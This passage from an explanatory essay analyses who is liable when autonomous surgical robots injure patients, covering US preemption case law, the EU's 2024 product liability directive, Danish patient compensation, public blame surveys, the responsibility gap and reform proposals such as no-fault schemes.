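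In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), a patient sued over the failure of a pacemaker lead that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route. The US Supreme Court let her claims proceed because this route does not set safety requirements for a device. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery. The Court held that federal law blocked the claims because the catheter had premarket approval, which does set such requirements. According to figures the Court quoted, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket application and 20 on a 510(k) submission. Claims that a company broke the FDA's own requirements can still proceed after Riegel. Whether federal law blocks claims over De Novo devices is less settled.

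All three robots that Lee and colleagues placed at level 3 were cleared through the 510(k) route, so under Lohr patients can generally sue their makers. If a robot like SRT-H required premarket approval, its maker would be protected under Riegel. Patients might then have a safer robot but fewer claims against its maker, and more of them would sue the surgeon and the hospital. A patient could still argue that the company had retrained the policy outside its approved change plan. Congress could remove this trade-off by allowing ordinary product claims against makers of devices with premarket approval.

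### Europe's new product liability directive

The EU has no equivalent of Riegel, and its new rules favour patients more. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability directive. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. As before, the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless.

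The text published by the Council of the European Union expressly treats software as a product. If one company builds the robot and another supplies a defective policy for it, the patient can claim full compensation from either company. A hospital that substantially retrains the policy without the maker's agreement counts as a manufacturer itself.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and the maker remains liable for harm caused by unexpected behaviour that the product's design allowed. Warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe. The maker must also allow for foreseeable lapses in users' concentration, which matters when a robot's safety depends on a surgeon watching it.

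Patients have usually struggled most with proof, because the maker holds the technical evidence. If a patient shows that her claim is plausible, the court can now order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, while protecting trade secrets. In some circumstances the court must also presume that part of her case is true.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
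|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose evidence as required | The robot was defective |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The robot was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | The robot was defective |
| The robot was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| The case is too complex for her to prove fully, but a defect or a causal link is likely | Whichever of the two she cannot prove |

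The maker can rebut each presumption. The second could apply to a robot that lacks legally required event logs, but the AI Act's logging duty will not bind medical device makers until August 2028, so a patient injured in 2027 could not rely on that duty.

A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. This defence would be weak if a robot mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct, since Way and colleagues described the illusion behind that mistake in 2003. The maker also cannot argue that the defect arose after the sale if it came from software under the maker's control.

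The directive covers only certain damage, including death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A patient therefore has no claim under it if a robot makes a permitted cut ten seconds too early but does no harm. An injured patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, as when a burnt duct gradually narrows.

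### Old robots and late laws

Two identical robots could be subject to different rules if a hospital bought one in 2025 and the other in 2027. Eversheds Sutherland expects the old and new regimes to run side by side for a time (*Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). An older robot can come under the new rules if a software update or its own continued learning substantially modifies it. The directive leaves the definition of "substantial" mainly to product safety law, so it may be hard to determine when a regularly retrained robot changes regime.

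Each member state also has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland still had no published draft, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there normally cannot sue a company on the directive alone, but national courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they could.

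The directive leaves negligence claims against surgeons and hospitals to national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. European patients can therefore get help proving a claim against the robot's maker, but whether they get any help proving one against the surgeon depends on the country.

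In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the government won't decide whether to legislate until after a final report, expected in late 2027.

### Liability after an attack

An attacker who makes a robot cut the wrong tissue is liable, but the patient may never find out who it was. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja examined what such a patient could do in Denmark. They thought a claim against the maker would probably succeed if the attack exploited a weakness inside the robot. If the attacker altered commands on the hospital's network, the hospital might be the right defendant, because the maker doesn't control that network. An overwhelming attack by a foreign state might count as force majeure, an extraordinary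 event that excuses the maker.

They wrote in January 2022, under the old directive. The new directive says that a third party's act does not reduce the maker's liability if the product was also defective, and it mentions attackers who exploit a security weakness. The maker might therefore still be liable if someone attacked the robot over the hospital's network. If the robot obeyed altered commands because it never checked who had sent them, the patient could argue that this was a defect.

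A Danish patient can avoid this dispute by applying online to the Patient Compensation Association, a public authority. It can pay if an equipment failure most probably caused the injury, whether the failure came from an attack, a worn cable or a software error. The authority gathers the evidence itself, and the regions that run the hospitals bear the cost. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja consider this the safest and quickest route to compensation. The manufacturer pays nothing, so this route gives it little reason to improve its security.

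### One bile duct, four findings

Suppose a robot removes part of a patient's common bile duct along with her gallbladder, and she needs major repair surgery. The table assumes that the American robot reached the market through the 510(k) route and that the European one went on sale after 9 December 2026.

| Finding | Who probably pays in the US | Who probably pays in the EU | What is unsettled |
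|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon approved a wrong plan | The surgeon's insurer, or the hospital as employer | The surgeon or hospital under national law, perhaps with the maker | When a confusing approval screen is a defect |
| The policy misidentified the duct | The maker, if the patient proves a design defect | The maker | Whether a robot that errs less often than surgeons can be defective |
| The hospital skipped an update | The hospital, perhaps with the maker | The hospital, with the maker if the robot was defective when sold | How to divide the cost |
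| No cause can be shown | Often nobody | The maker, if a defect is likely; in Denmark, probably the public scheme | How likely "likely" has to be |

If the plan wrongly named the common bile duct and the surgeon approved it without reading it, negligence is easy to prove. The hospital may share the liability if its staff loaded another patient's plan. The maker's liability depends on the design of the screen. A button marked "next planned step" that does not name the duct encourages the kind of lapse in concentration that makers must expect under the directive. If the screen is defective, the surgeon's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient, though the maker may be able to recover some of it from the surgeon or hospital.

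**The misidentified duct** is the hardest case to settle. Suppose the robot cuts the wrong duct about three times in 10,000 operations, compared with at least 15 times for human surgeons. The maker would argue that the public is not entitled to expect a safer robot. The patient would argue that nobody expects a machine to cut out part of a healthy bile duct, and that this is an obvious malfunction. The directive does not specify whether a court should compare the robot with a surgeon, with another robot or with perfection.

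A better comparison than a surgeon would be the same robot with a practical safeguard added. If an inexpensive dye check would have revealed the mistake, a robot that cut without one may be defective even if it is safer than a surgeon. The maker could reply that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. In many US states, the patient would have to show that the safeguard was a reasonable alternative design.

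If the hospital skipped an update, the patient needs to prove that the update would have prevented the cut. Investigators could test this by replaying the recorded images through the newer version. The hospital might say that it was still testing the update. This is a reasonable justification for a short delay, because retraining can make a policy worse. Under the directive, the maker is not liable if the only defect is the lack of a safety update that it supplied and the owner failed to install. But if the robot was already defective when it went on sale, the hospital's failure to update it does not reduce the maker's liability to the patient.

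**No cause can be shown.** Experts might put the chance that the robot was defective at 40%, that the surgeon was careless at 35% and that the hospital was at fault at 25%. A patient who has to prove each claim to more than 50% would then lose all three, even though somebody was to blame. Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital shows how this can happen. A da Vinci robot displayed error messages during Roland Mracek's prostate operation, and the team finished with ordinary keyhole instruments. He sued Intuitive over the bleeding and impotence that followed, but he had no expert to say that the robot was defective or had caused his injuries. A federal court rejected the claim in 2009, and an appeal court agreed in 2010.

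Some American courts help patients who were unconscious when they were injured. In Ybarra v. Spangard (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the California Supreme Court required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened. Many other courts have refused to go that far. The directive helps the patient only in claims against the maker. In a complex case, she has to show that a defect is "likely", which the directive treats as less demanding than the usual standard in many countries. It gives no percentage, so courts in different countries might disagree on whether a 40% probability is enough.

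### Whom the public blames

Common views of who deserves blame may influence jurors and legislators. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 2,191 people in 78 countries during 2020. Each participant read five short stories in which a patient was harmed, then chose the party most responsible.

| What happened | Most common answer |
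|---|---|
| A surgeon operating remotely cut a major vessel | The surgeon, 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope gave the surgeon false information about a vessel | The manufacturer, 69.6% |
| A robot misplaced a spinal screw that the surgeon had planned correctly | The manufacturer, 63.4% |
| A robot replaced a hip as planned, but the pain got worse | The surgeon, 45.6% |
| A robot made all the decisions and could not manage a complication | The manufacturer, 36.7% |

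In the last story, 33.4% of respondents chose the surgeon and 23.3% the hospital. Respondents largely agreed when they could identify a specific mistake by the surgeon or the machine. In the story about the telescope, which resembles the allegations about TruDi, most blamed the manufacturer even though the surgeon had cut the vessel.

The sample does not represent the public of any country, because the researchers recruited people through their social networks and paid others a dollar each on an online platform. The stories also differed in more than the robot's autonomy. In the story about the screw, an investigation had cleared the surgeon of programming the robot wrongly, but the last story included no such finding, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information.

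### The moral crumple zone and the responsibility gap

Jamjoom and colleagues take the 33.4% who blamed the surgeon as support for Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, in which people blame an accident on someone who had little power to prevent it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

The survey is weaker support than it looks, because some respondents may have blamed the surgeon for referring the patient for the procedure, even though the surgeon had no part in the robot's decisions. People can also be biased the other way. Pai and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars in which people blamed the automation and its creators more harshly than they would have blamed a human driver, and were inclined to award victims more money.

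In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash had she been attentive, so the case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers alert. A surgeon with a fifth of a second to stop a robotic arm has a much better excuse. The law can avoid scapegoating such a surgeon by judging only the decisions the surgeon had time to make.

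The responsibility gap is the worry that nobody will deserve the blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that the maker of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do and the operator cannot control it, so holding either responsible would be unjust. If a robot running a learned policy cuts the common bile duct because of an unusual fold of tissue, its engineers could honestly say they never foresaw it.

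The maker of a surgical robot cannot predict which patient will lose part of her bile duct, but it can estimate how many in 10,000 will, and it decides to sell the robot anyway. Selling it without an estimate would be careless. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) argues that people have other ways to hold someone responsible, such as demanding an explanation and changes. Product liability also requires no moral blame. These arguments don't fully answer *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (Danaher, 2016), which points out that victims often want somebody to deserve punishment. Money won't satisfy them if nobody was seriously careless. In the survey, only 308 of 10,955 answers (2.8%) included a comment that nobody was responsible, which suggests that people don't readily accept such an outcome.

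### Proposals for reform

The most radical proposal is to make the robot itself a legal person that can owe compensation. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and in 2020 Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. A robot has only the money it is given, so the patient would be relying on insurance. Personhood could leave the patient worse off if a maker transferred its liability to a robot with too little cover. Esposito and colleagues note that Parliament also proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund in 2017. Either could exist without making robots legal persons.

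A simpler reform would make the manufacturer pay whenever its robot removes tissue without permission, even if the patient cannot prove a defect. The manufacturer can improve the robot's control policy and spread the cost of injuries over all operations. If an injury cost $400,000 on average, a robot that cut the wrong duct once in 3,000 operations would add about $130 to the price of each operation, and one that did so once in 300 would add about $1,300. Safer robots would therefore be cheaper to insure. However, surgeons pay only for injuries caused by carelessness. If a third of human bile duct injuries led to payment, a robot as safe as a surgeon would cost three times as much in compensation, and hospitals might avoid it for that reason alone. The manufacturer would also pay for mistakes it could not prevent, such as when the robot is given the wrong patient's plan.

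Under enterprise liability, the hospital would be liable for all negligence during the operation, whoever employed the people involved. Abraham and Weiler proposed this for American medicine in 1994. A patient would no longer have to work out whether the surgeon, a nurse or a technician had made the mistake. The hospital also already controls training, maintenance and the choice of robot. But the hospital cannot inspect a learned policy as the manufacturer can, and a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to make the manufacturer share the cost. The original proposal would still require proof that somebody was negligent.

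No-fault compensation helps most when nobody can find the cause of an injury. New Zealand has had such a scheme for accidents since 1974, and Denmark has one for patients. The directive allows countries to use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. A scheme for surgical robots could charge a fee for each operation based on the model's injury record, which would restore the incentive to prevent injuries that the Danish system lacks. After paying the patient, the scheme could use the robot's logs to recover money from a careless maker or hospital.

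The scheme would also need a clear rule for when to pay. Denmark's rule on failed equipment might not cover a robot that cut the wrong duct while working exactly as its makers had trained it, though Denmark's rule on severe and rare complications might. It would be simpler to pay whenever a robot injures a patient by removing tissue she had not agreed to lose, except in an emergency. The patient would then need her consent form and evidence of what the robot removed, but would not need to explain why the robot removed it.
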